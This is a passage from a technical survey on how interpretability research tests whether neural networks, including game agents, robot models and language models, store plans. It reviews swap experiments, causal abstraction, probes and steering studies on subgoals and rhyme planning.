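Even a score of 0% does not rule out a slot code here, because the agent may be replanning and storing each new plan in slots. Researchers could check this by decoding the plan immediately after the swap, before the agent overwrites it. They could also repeat the swap before every move, as Bush and colleagues did with their edits. If the slots are numbered from the current move, though, the second move shifts into the first slot once the agent has moved, and the repeated swap has to be applied there.

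Each arrow in the Sokoban network is tied to a square, so no fixed location in the network represents "move 2". A fair test would use variables such as "the direction in which the next box leaves this square".

### Why plans are harder to test than sums

The moves of a plan depend on one another, unlike x + y and z, whose values can be combined freely. Changing the second move of URR to L gives ULR, which ends one square above the start, two squares to the left of where URR ends. If the exit is at the end of URR, ULR misses it, and on another board ULR might run into a wall. An agent that checks its plans should reject ULR. A failed swap can therefore mean either that the plan has no separate parts, or that it has them and the agent rejected the new combination because they no longer fit.

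The researchers could add the check to their algorithm so that it outputs the repaired plan. But the more repair they allow, the harder it is to tell whether the agent repairs its plan or discards it and makes a new one.

Careful level design avoids much of this problem. Suppose the agent has to pass three walls in a row, each with a gap on the left and a gap on the right, and the two paths meet again before the next wall. This gives eight routes, and any choice at one wall fits any choice at the others. If both gaps are equally far away, the agent also has no reason to reject a swapped choice. Researchers would still need pairs of levels in which the agent chooses differently at the middle wall, but these should be possible to find, since small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes make the Sokoban network switch routes. There is also some reason to expect a swapped choice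 to last, because edits to that network could make it stick to one of two equally good options.

Existing edits to Sokoban networks show that the plan matters, but they do not test whether swapping in one step from another plan has the exact effect a proposed algorithm predicts.

Chess networks such as Leela pose a different problem because they output only the first move. With four possible first moves, the 64 plans above would produce only four different outputs, and the proposed algorithm would usually predict that swapping the second move leaves the output unchanged. Letting the network play on would not help, because it carries nothing over to the next position. The algorithm therefore has to describe how later moves determine the first one, so that researchers can run swaps like the one suggested earlier for "rook to h4".

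### A transformer that works back from the goal

Finding a path through a tree is simple enough to avoid most of these difficulties. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to do this. The input lists the connections of a random 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root. The model then outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen.

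Starting from the root, it is not obvious which branch leads to the goal. Starting from the goal is easier, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues proposed that the network uses this *backward chaining*:

1. The first layer stores the parent in each connection alongside the child, and copies the goal to the last position of the input.
2. The attention head in each later layer looks up the parent of the node reached so far and writes it to the last position.

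With six layers, the network can climb at most five connections this way. The second layer should write the goal's parent, the third layer its grandparent, and so on.

The researchers tested the proposal with *causal scrubbing*, which makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the proposal is correct. They replaced a head's output with its output from a different tree in which the same node is the same number of connections above the goal. If the head writes only that node, the rest of the other tree should not affect the result. For paths of up to five connections, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

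This is good evidence that the nodes are separate parts, because a part taken from one tree works in another. In Smolensky's terms, each node's role is its distance from the goal. But the heads do not share weights, so the network had to learn the same lookup separately for each distance. The network therefore has little of the reuse across positions that a stricter definition of a compositional code requires.

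Causal scrubbing can't distinguish a head that works as proposed from one that does nothing, since replacing the output of either would leave performance unchanged. A stronger test would be to swap in a different node and predict the new answer. The results on longer paths are somewhat reassuring, because the same replacement in the last two layers made the network confidently wrong. Those heads therefore matter, but they do something that the proposal leaves out.

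For goals more than five connections away, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions whose content it does not otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them in the later layers. Overwriting these positions after the fourth layer had no effect on paths of up to four connections and almost none at five, but it considerably worsened performance on longer paths. The network also has a fallback rule, which favours children of the current node that are not dead ends.

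The network meets only part of the definition of planning. A tree has one path to each goal, so there are no alternative routes to compare. The network also must recompute the path for each node it outputs. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only inputs that list the connections from the leaves upwards, and warned that language models may solve such problems differently. A model that can write out its reasoning does not need a layer for every step. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

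### Any algorithm in any network

DAS searches for a map between the network and the algorithm that makes the swaps succeed, and a flexible enough search might succeed with any network. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper contains an early sign of this. On small networks with random weights, DAS did no better than chance, but its score rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result about maps that are reversible but otherwise unrestricted. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps between real inputs, if five conditions hold:

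1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and game boards are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition matters most. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in its own coordinate. After the swap, the map computes the correct answer and picks activations that lead to it, which exist by the third condition. Because the map itself runs the algorithm, two planning algorithms that choose the same routes would both fit the same agent perfectly, even if only one has a slot for each move.

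The experiments go beyond the theorem because the maps also worked on networks that cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible non-linear map reached an IIA of over 80% for a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the model has to name who receives something. Non-linear maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm to untrained models of every size. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% from the start. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

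They call the resulting choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way, while unrestricted maps find variables everywhere, and there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow between these extremes.

### Restricting the map and testing it on new plans

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps. This makes sense if networks usually store variables linearly, but a plan might be an exception. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied networks that memorise a sequence and repeat it. The larger networks used a separate linear subspace for the item at each position, much like a slot code. The smallest networks gave each item a direction and marked its position by the size of the vector. That code also has reusable parts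 and an order, but a linear map cannot separate the positions.

Simple maps can also find variables that are not there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that pushes the output a certain way. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, they found a two-dimensional subspace where a swap could remove the carry from an addition such as 27 + 64, changing the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting this subspace lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it. A supposed variable for an agent's second move could likewise combine a direction that identifies the board with one that pushes the agent left.

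Deleting the subspace does not expose every false match. The holistic code with 64 units passes that test, although it has no parts. Suppose the rest of the network chooses each move by adding up the votes of the active plan units. A rotation can then isolate four sums, each over the 16 units whose plans share a second move. Replacing URR's sums with DLL's lowers the URR unit to 15/16 and the other fifteen units with "right" in second place to −1/16, and raises the sixteen units with "left" in second place to 1/16. The votes for the second move then add up to 0 for "right" and 1 for "left". The votes for the first and third moves stay the same, so the agent follows ULR. The same swap works for every pair of plans, so IIA is 100%. Deleting the four sums would also erase the second move, just as deleting a genuine variable would.

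One way to detect the false match is to compare the swapped activations with those of ordinary plans. In the slot code, the swapped activations are identical to those of an agent that planned ULR by itself, but in the holistic code they are a mixture of 32 units that no ordinary plan would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless departures from a network's normal activity and departures that create misleading effects, as this mixture does.

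A better way is to test the map on plans that were missing from its training. Holding back only some of the swaps is not enough, because the same plans would then appear in both training and testing. As with probes, a map for the slot code still works on the new plans, but one for the holistic code does not. Sutter and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in language models. Their non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new.

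*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) answers the dilemma by appealing to this kind of generalisation. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. But most of these matches explain very little, because people want an explanation to predict what the network will do with inputs they have not tried. On this view, no single class of maps is right for every network, and a three-slot account of an agent's plans is a good explanation if a map fitted to some plans correctly predicts the effect of swapping steps in others.

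## Combining subgoals in orders the network never saw

An account of how an agent plans should hold for plans the agent has never made. Researchers can test this by training an agent on some combinations of steps and testing it on others. If its plans have reusable parts, it should manage the new combinations. Researchers must find where the network stores a variable before they can swap it between plans, but a recombination test can start from behaviour alone. Running the Sokoban network on larger boards came close to such a test, although it mainly required longer plans.

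### Choosing what to withhold

A valid test uses familiar parts in a new combination. *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts a robot task as a test only if the training demonstrations include every type of skill the task needs, but never in the same arrangement. For instance, a robot that has always started a routine with its left arm might have to start with its right. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) does not count moving an object to a new place as a new combination.

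Near-duplicates are harder to rule out. Suppose researchers withhold the plan "up, right, right" but train on "up, right, left" and "down, right, right". A network that stores pairs of consecutive moves has then seen both "up, right" and "right, right", and only has to join them. Withholding every plan in which "right" follows "up" is safer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) took a similar precaution with arithmetic puzzles, withholding the formula A/B + C and all the four-number formulas derived from it, such as A/B + C + D. The language model still learned to use the withheld formulas. It could already write them before this training, but very rarely for the right puzzles.

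Success rates can fall sharply as combinations overlap less with those in training. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on a limited set of combined tasks. VLA models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model completed 40.0% of the combinations it had trained on, 15.0% of those that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% of those with no overlap.

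An agent with reusable skills can still score low, because it may choose the wrong order, switch skills at the wrong time, or fail to carry out a skill. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct order, and then the correct timing as well. The best of the four models they compared completed 10.0% of tasks when given the whole instruction at once, 17.4% with the order supplied, and 19.7% with both. Most of its failures were therefore in execution. Skills often failed because the previous skill had left the robot and the objects in positions where the next skill had never started during training. Before concluding that an agent cannot recombine its skills, researchers should test each skill alone from the starting positions that the new order creates.

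### A network that imitates agents with hidden goals

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) ran a recombination test that also intervenes on a network's activations. They trained networks to imitate agents that pursue a series of subgoals (intermediate states on the way to a final goal).

One environment is a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured squares and four walls in random positions. The agent has to visit certain colours in a set order, and the episode ends if it steps on the wrong one. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair is one subgoal, labelled A, B, C or D. In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" has to control eight joints to walk between coloured areas, and each subgoal is a single colour.

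The tasks are well chosen to avoid near-duplicates between training and test. In both environments, the training data never include B straight after A, C after B, D after C or A after D, but include all 16 three-subgoal tasks that avoid these transitions. The test tasks consist entirely of the withheld transitions. The grid task is A, B, C, D, A, B, twice as long as any training task, and the ant task is A, B, C, D. Because the colours change position between episodes, the agents in the training data approach each one from many parts of the board, so the new orders should create few unfamiliar starting positions.

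The networks, a transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant, learned to predict each agent's next action and observation from everything that came before. The recordings contained no rewards, subgoal labels or task descriptions, so to predict well, a network had to infer where the agent was heading.

Linear probes on the transformer could partly decode the agent's current subgoal. Their accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, where chance would give 25%. Much higher accuracy may be impossible, because an agent's first steps towards one colour are often the same as its first steps towards another. The probes became more confident in the right subgoal as the agent's actions revealed more about it. The subgoal remained decodable in the later layers, although accuracy dropped near the output in networks that had trained for a long time.

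### One controller for each subgoal

To test whether the network can use these subgoals, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate controller for each one. If **e** is the residual stream at one time step, the controller for subgoal g changes it to

**e** + U_g**e**,

where U_g is a learned matrix. In the grid, U_g has rank 16, so it responds to at most 16 directions in the 256-number vector and can change it along at most 16. The ant's controllers had no such limit. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network's weights and trained each controller to improve the network's predictions while an agent was pursuing that subgoal. The controllers never saw the withheld transitions either.

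For the test, the researchers let the network choose the actions. They switched on the controllers in the order the new task required, moving to the next one whenever the agent completed a subgoal. The agent had a high success rate on the new tasks without further training of the network.

This worked best with the controllers near the middle of the network, in both environments and for networks of different depths. It worked less well near the input or the output, even though probes could decode the subgoal well in the later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a specific movement, so a change near the output leaves too few. Researchers who choose a layer by probe accuracy alone may therefore pick one where they can decode the subgoal but can't easily change it.

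The controllers may contribute some of the skill. A rank-16 matrix of this size can have about 8,000 adjustable weights, and what it adds depends on the current activations, so it can do more than a fixed steering vector. But controllers generalised better when the network had trained for longer, which suggests that they rely on what the network has learned. A useful control would be to train a controller for an invented subgoal, such as a pair of colours that never occurred together. If it worked just as well, the controllers could be adding new behaviour instead of activating subgoals the network already represents.

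### Finding the switching points without labels

These controllers need someone to label the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a *metacontroller*, a second network that learns to produce controllers from unlabelled recordings. It describes each controller with a short code **z** of eight numbers. At every time step it proposes a new code, **z**_new, and a gate β between 0 and 1 sets how much of it to adopt:

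**z**_t = β_t**z**_new + (1 − β_t)**z**_{t−1}.

When β is near 0, the old code stays in place and the agent keeps pursuing the same subgoal, but when β is near 1, the new code replaces the old one.

During training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole recording, including the future, because an agent's subgoal may become clear only when the agent reaches it. The gate uses only the past, so it can also work on new tasks. The metacontroller learns to improve the network's predictions of the agent's actions, while a penalty limits how much information the codes can carry. Keeping one code for a whole subgoal is an efficient way to stay within that limit.

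Training did not directly penalise frequent switching, but the gate learned to stay near 0 and jump towards 1 when the agent changed subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match between these jumps and the subgoal changes as essentially perfect, even for the ant, whose movements have no obvious breaks. When they let the underlying network's weights change along with the metacontroller, the gate usually switched only once, at the start. The division into subgoals therefore seems to depend on what the network had already learned from predicting actions.

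The tests of single codes gave weaker results. The researchers took codes that had been active when the ant reached a colour and inserted them partway through walks on other boards. The ant reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. In a second test, on a transition missing from training, success rose from 10% to 24%. This test also shows some reuse across positions in a plan, because the codes came from walks in which the ant visited the intended colour first. The codes came from random sampling on different boards, which adds noise, but they still failed most of the time. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that the codes represent subgoals independently of context.

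To solve complete tasks, the researchers trained a small additional network to choose the codes by trial and error, rewarding it only for finishing the whole task. It learned to solve the tasks with a high success rate. Ordinary fine-tuning, which explores one action at a time, did not succeed within a million episodes, because the original network completed the task only about once in a million attempts and so almost never received a reward to learn from.

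### Reusable subgoals without a stored plan

In the experiment with labelled subgoals, the researchers supplied the order and timing of the subgoals. With the metacontroller, the gate supplied the timing and the additional network learned the order. The original network did not have to choose the order in either case. The results are good evidence that the original network has reusable representations of subgoals, but they don't show that it stores a plan made up of several subgoals.

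Training did little to encourage the network to store a plan, because the recording contains almost no information about the second subgoal while an agent is heading for its first. Two different subgoals can follow any given one, so a probe for the *next* subgoal could probably do little better than guess between them. Nobody had told the network which task to do, so its near-zero success on the test task is also weak evidence about whether it can combine subgoals by itself.

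A stored plan would be more useful to a network that had to work out the order of its subgoals itself, such as fetching a key before opening a door. Researchers could then look for "open the door" in the activations while the agent is still fetching the key, and replace it with a different subgoal before the agent reaches the door.

The subgoals in the grid may not have parts of their own either. Each consists of two colours that always appear in the same order, and a single controller takes the agent to both. The network could represent the two visits separately or store each pair as one pattern.

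### Skills and recorded movements in robots

Robot models offer a similar test on more complicated tasks. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) studied π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put a bowl on a cabinet. The model usually failed when asked to put the cream cheese on the cabinet, although it had learned to reach both places.

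For each familiar task, Li averaged the model's activations at the words of the instruction. If **T**₁ and **T**₂ are these averages for two tasks, the intervention changes the activations **h** at those words to

**h** + (1 − 2α)(**T**₁ − **T**₂),

where α rises from 0 to 1 over the episode. The change at first favours task 1 and suppresses task 2, fades to nothing halfway through, and then does the reverse. On 20 new combinations, it raised success from 9% to 83%. Simply replacing the first task's written instruction with the second's halfway through raised success to 69%, so most of the gain was available without touching the activations. As with the subgoal controllers, the experimenter supplied the order.

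Li also found that the reusable parts differed from what their names suggest. When orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, the model picked up the juice using the activations for the wine-bottle task, although the bottle was elsewhere in view. The activations for "pick up the wine bottle" apparently encoded something closer to "go to this location and grasp".

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) stored a model's activations at every time step of one task, then copied them into the same model as it faced a different scene and instruction. For the model π0.5, they used two layers near the end of the part that generates movements. Over 1,968 episodes, its actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the instructed one 99.6% of the time. The figures for the models SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 were 52.1% and 57.0%. These percentages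 leave out steps where the resemblance was nearly equal. Random changes of the same size had no effect beyond chance.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm followed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, but never did so without the recording. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on empty air or picked up whatever was there. Without the inserted activations, the same model went to the object's new position.

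Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movement programs tied to fixed coordinates. That describes the copied activations well, but perhaps not the whole model. Activations this close to the output probably already contain movements computed for the original scene, so copying them is similar to replaying those movements. The subgoal controllers act earlier in the network, and the remaining layers then compute a route around the current walls. Together, the studies suggest that a transferred part can behave like a subgoal or like a recorded movement, depending heavily on where researchers take it from. Consistent with this, Grant and colleagues could restore the choice of goal without an instruction in four of five robot models by editing the part that processes language and images.

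### A separate subspace for each future step

None of these experiments found several future subgoals stored at once. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen et al., 2025) proposes how the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, could store several at once. The proposed network has a separate group of neurons for each future time step, and different neurons within each group represent different locations. Connections between the groups encode which locations the agent can reach from one another, and the activity of all the groups settles together into a route. This is a slot code whose fillers are locations instead of moves.

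Jensen and colleagues built such a network by hand and compared it with ordinary recurrent networks trained on planning tasks. The trained networks developed subspaces that matched particular future time steps, and when the researchers disturbed the networks' activity, they responded much as the theory predicts. Unlike the hand-built network, the trained networks also had connections between time steps that are far apart, and less rewarding routes behaved differently after a disturbance.

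The hand-built network can adapt when the goal moves partway through a trial, without any change to its connections, because its input specifies the reward for each location at each future time. One *eLife* reviewer objected that this input may already contain most of the plan, which would leave the network little to work out. Another asked whether the subspaces are specific to planning, since networks trained on tasks of fixed length often develop activity that tracks progress through a trial. The tasks were also short, with few possible routes.

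As with any slot code, separate subspaces do not guarantee that the network can reuse a step at another time. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a different model that also holds several future actions in nearly separate subspaces and reuses those subspaces to produce a sequence forwards or backwards. A recombination test for the networks that Jensen and colleagues trained could withhold one location at one time step from training, while including that location at other time steps and other locations at that time step. If the network could then plan a route through the missing combination, and the pattern for that location from another time step also worked at the withheld time step, the results would be evidence for both an ordered plan and reusable steps.

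## Language models that plan words and action sequences

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most of its training consists of predicting the next one. It can often do this well without planning. Rhyming without planning is harder, because the last word of a line has to match the sound of an earlier line and also make sense in its own. If the model doesn't consider the rhyme until the last word, there may be no rhyming word that fits what it has already written.

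In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the first account of how a language model produces a rhyme. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), features for possible last words, including "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

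*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds that the team injected features for a chosen word and got that word in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, but found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. The model is proprietary, so outside researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in other models.

### Preparing for a word

Hanna and Ameisen turned these findings into a causal definition. A model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes the model both to produce the word more than one token later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might later cause the model to write "Austin". But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital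 was, so this would not be backward planning. The definition is weaker than Bush and colleagues' definition for agents, because the model doesn't have to evaluate the planned word or compare it with alternatives.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

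In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Multiplying them also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which suggests they have an early form of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

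Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely directly or through other features. When they changed the planning features while freezing all the others, the effect became much weaker, so most of it normally passes through other features, such as those for "say a/an".

Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would be a holistic code for a two-word plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a single unit is less plausible. Smaller models make errors that support this reply, writing "there are 1 dog" even when they can work out the number. This would be odd if "is 1" were a single unit.

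### Do models prepare a whole line?

Couplets require planning further ahead, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. The largest Qwen3 model Hanna and Ameisen analyzed rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without steering towards the new rhyme, then had the model complete both kinds of line under that steering. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so steering had apparently not changed the earlier words to lead up to it. Most of the time, the model seems to start the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending make it attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

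Maar and colleagues found more evidence that models prepare for a rhyme before they reach it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using steering vectors computed from the average difference between lines with two different rhymes. They then took the second line of each couplet, removed its last word, and had the model complete it with the first line removed. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme at similar rates, so the words before the rhyme had also changed to favour it.

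The two results may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues' test avoids that problem, but words that rhyme can also share a topic, as "night", "light" and "bright" do, so a vector for "-ight" may change what the line is about. A line about the evening could easily end in "night" without the model having planned the word.

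Some evidence suggests that models also prepare over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active shortly before the model wrote it. They injected such features into the openings of children's stories. When the resulting text was coherent and contained the word, the models, especially the larger ones, sometimes built a phrase around it, such as "in the night".

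Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with scale but develops separately for different tasks. The models use different circuits for choosing grammatical articles and writing couplets, and they probably learn to plan first on common tasks that matter most for predicting text. Maar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma 2 9B uses different attention heads for different tasks. In four couplets, two heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering, but the heads that carry rhyme information contributed little when the model answered questions.

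In those questions, steering at the question mark changed both the answer and the article before it in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence that models plan even when they have only a billion weights. This evidence is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's, because a vector computed from questions with answers like "a heart" and "an eye" may contain information about the article itself.

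### Rhymes that a model stores but does not use

Ma and Rui most clearly show the difference between information that is present in a model and information that the model uses. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final rhyming word from activations at either the line break or the first word of the new line. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, the probes at the line break did clearly better. In ordinary text, probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. The models therefore seem to gather information about the rhyme specifically at the line break.

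To test whether the models use it, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the last word of the first line in the source run. The table shows the results of copying activations at every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word (%) | Patched at the line break (%) |
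|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B depends on the line break. Patching a single layer at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). The layer-by-layer results also show the information moving from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching the rhyme word changes the rhyme up to about layer 30. After that, it has much less effect, and patching the line break begins to work.

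Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads bring from the rhyme word to the line break, 57% of completions switched rhyme. That is about 90% of the effect of patching the whole line break. Changing random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% estimate is rough because the experiment used only five pairs of first lines.

Size alone does not explain why this model differs from the others. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger but does not depend on the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in both Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model that Ma and Rui did not test.

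Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may hold only the required rhyme sound rather than a planned word. The first line already determines that sound, and the five heads could just be copying it to the line break. Ma and Rui counted any rhyme with the other word as a success, so their patching results do not show whether the model had chosen a particular word. The features for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence of such a choice. The other models can look back at the rhyme word whenever they need it, so they do not have to store a plan at the line break.

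Attempts to find Haiku's mechanism in small models have mostly failed. In April 2026, Jacopin reported a replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but a correction in July substantially narrowed the claim. As in Haiku, changing the features worked at one position, but that position was the last token of the prompt. The same change at the line break did nothing. In Jacopin's main example, the prompt stops right before the rhyming word, and injecting a feature for "around" there raised the word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. This shows that the feature can influence the next word, but evidence of forward planning would require an effect on a later word.

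*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the test under more conditions and again found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme. This does not refute the original result because, by the paper's estimate, the open models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and the tools for extracting their features are much less detailed.

### Predicting the events of a story

A couplet requires the model to plan only one distant word, but a story could require it to plan a sequence of events. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories. Another language model then divided the stories into 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world.

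Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a baseline that used only how common each type was. This accuracy could come from clues in the story so far rather than from a plan. If two characters have just quarrelled, for instance, a change in their relationship is likely whether or not the model has planned one. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a separate model's numerical summaries of the text. The probes on the story-writing models' activations reliably beat the new probes only for the next event.

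Jung and colleagues also tried to control the stories by adding a probe's direction for social events to the activations. In OLMo-3.1-32B, one setting raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite setting lowered it by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, the probe worked about as well as in OLMo, but steering in either direction reduced social events at higher strengths, and many of the stories broke down. Even the OLMo result is not evidence of a stored sequence, because the change was applied at every token and made the whole story more or less social, without replacing one planned event with another.

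### Reading an agent's next moves

Language-model agents are closer to the Sokoban network, because their outputs are actions in an environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through text grids between 7 and 15 squares on each side. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose to move up, down, left or right.

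The researchers trained a small transformer as a probe to predict the agent's next ten actions. Its input was the activations at three tokens, either just before or just after the model's first round of reasoning. The probe predicted all ten actions at once, so it could not use its prediction for one action to predict the next. A prediction of length N counted as correct only if all of the first N actions were right.

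The two-layer probe predicted the next action correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after the reasoning and 41.5% of the time from activations before it. For the next five actions, the activations before the reasoning gave the better result, at 7.3%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the broader route towards its immediate action.

They compare these scores with random guessing among four actions, which gets N actions in a row right with probability 0.25^N, or about 0.1% for five actions. This comparison makes the 7.3% score for five actions look more impressive than it is, because routes to a goal are much more predictable than random sequences. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, the agent rarely needs to go down or left, and guessing between the two useful directions would get all five actions right 3.1% of the time.

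Agents also tend to keep going in the same direction. Suppose a probe could read only the next move, with 41.5% accuracy, and always guessed that the agent would repeat it four times. If the agent repeated its previous move 65% of the time (an illustrative figure, since the real one will depend on the walls), the probe would get all five actions right in about 7.4% of cases. A probe with no information beyond the first move could match the result.

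The scores for longer sequences also suggest that some routes are easy to predict. The probe got six actions right in 5.0% of cases and seven in 3.8%. When its first five predictions were right, the sixth was also right about 68% of the time, much more often than its first prediction was right overall.

In the same study, separate probes located the agent and the goal to within about two squares on average, but recovered the walls less well. These approximate positions are enough to predict roughly which way the agent will go, so the probe could get a sense of direction without any information about a planned route. A larger probe did not do consistently better, but that does not rule out this much simpler shortcut. Better baselines would use the direction of the goal, repeat the predicted first move, or always choose the most common route for a given layout.

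What a probe can predict also depends on when the activations are measured. Before the model starts reasoning, its activations depend only on the prompt, so two runs on the same grid start with the same activations even if the agent later takes different routes. A probe at this point can learn what the agent tends to do on such a grid, but not which route it will choose in a particular run. After the reasoning, the activations can differ between runs. The best test would be whether a probe can then distinguish runs on the same grid that diverge several moves later. Even then, the plan might be in the reasoning text instead of hidden in the activations, so the probe would have to predict the route more accurately than a predictor that reads that text.

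The results also do not establish that the agent uses what the probes find. When the researchers patched single layers at the tokens that the probes read, the agent's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the action. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and patching every layer at the last token is close to choosing its action directly, so neither intervention isolates a plan between the input and the action.

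An agent that had considered several routes might also hold information about the ones it did not take. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports this for models trained to find paths. It measures how much information the activations share with a correct but unchosen branch, relative to an unrelated one. In models trained to predict only the next token, this ratio fell from 7.6 on short problems to 1.45 on longer ones, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. In models trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratio fell from 6.3 to 1.8, but accuracy stayed nearly the same.

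*Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible explanations for why a decoder can recover information about a branch the model did not choose. The activations may encode relations in the environment, the model may have worked out the consequences of each option, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer. More than one of these could be true at once, but only the second would be evidence of planning.

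### Models trained on written plans

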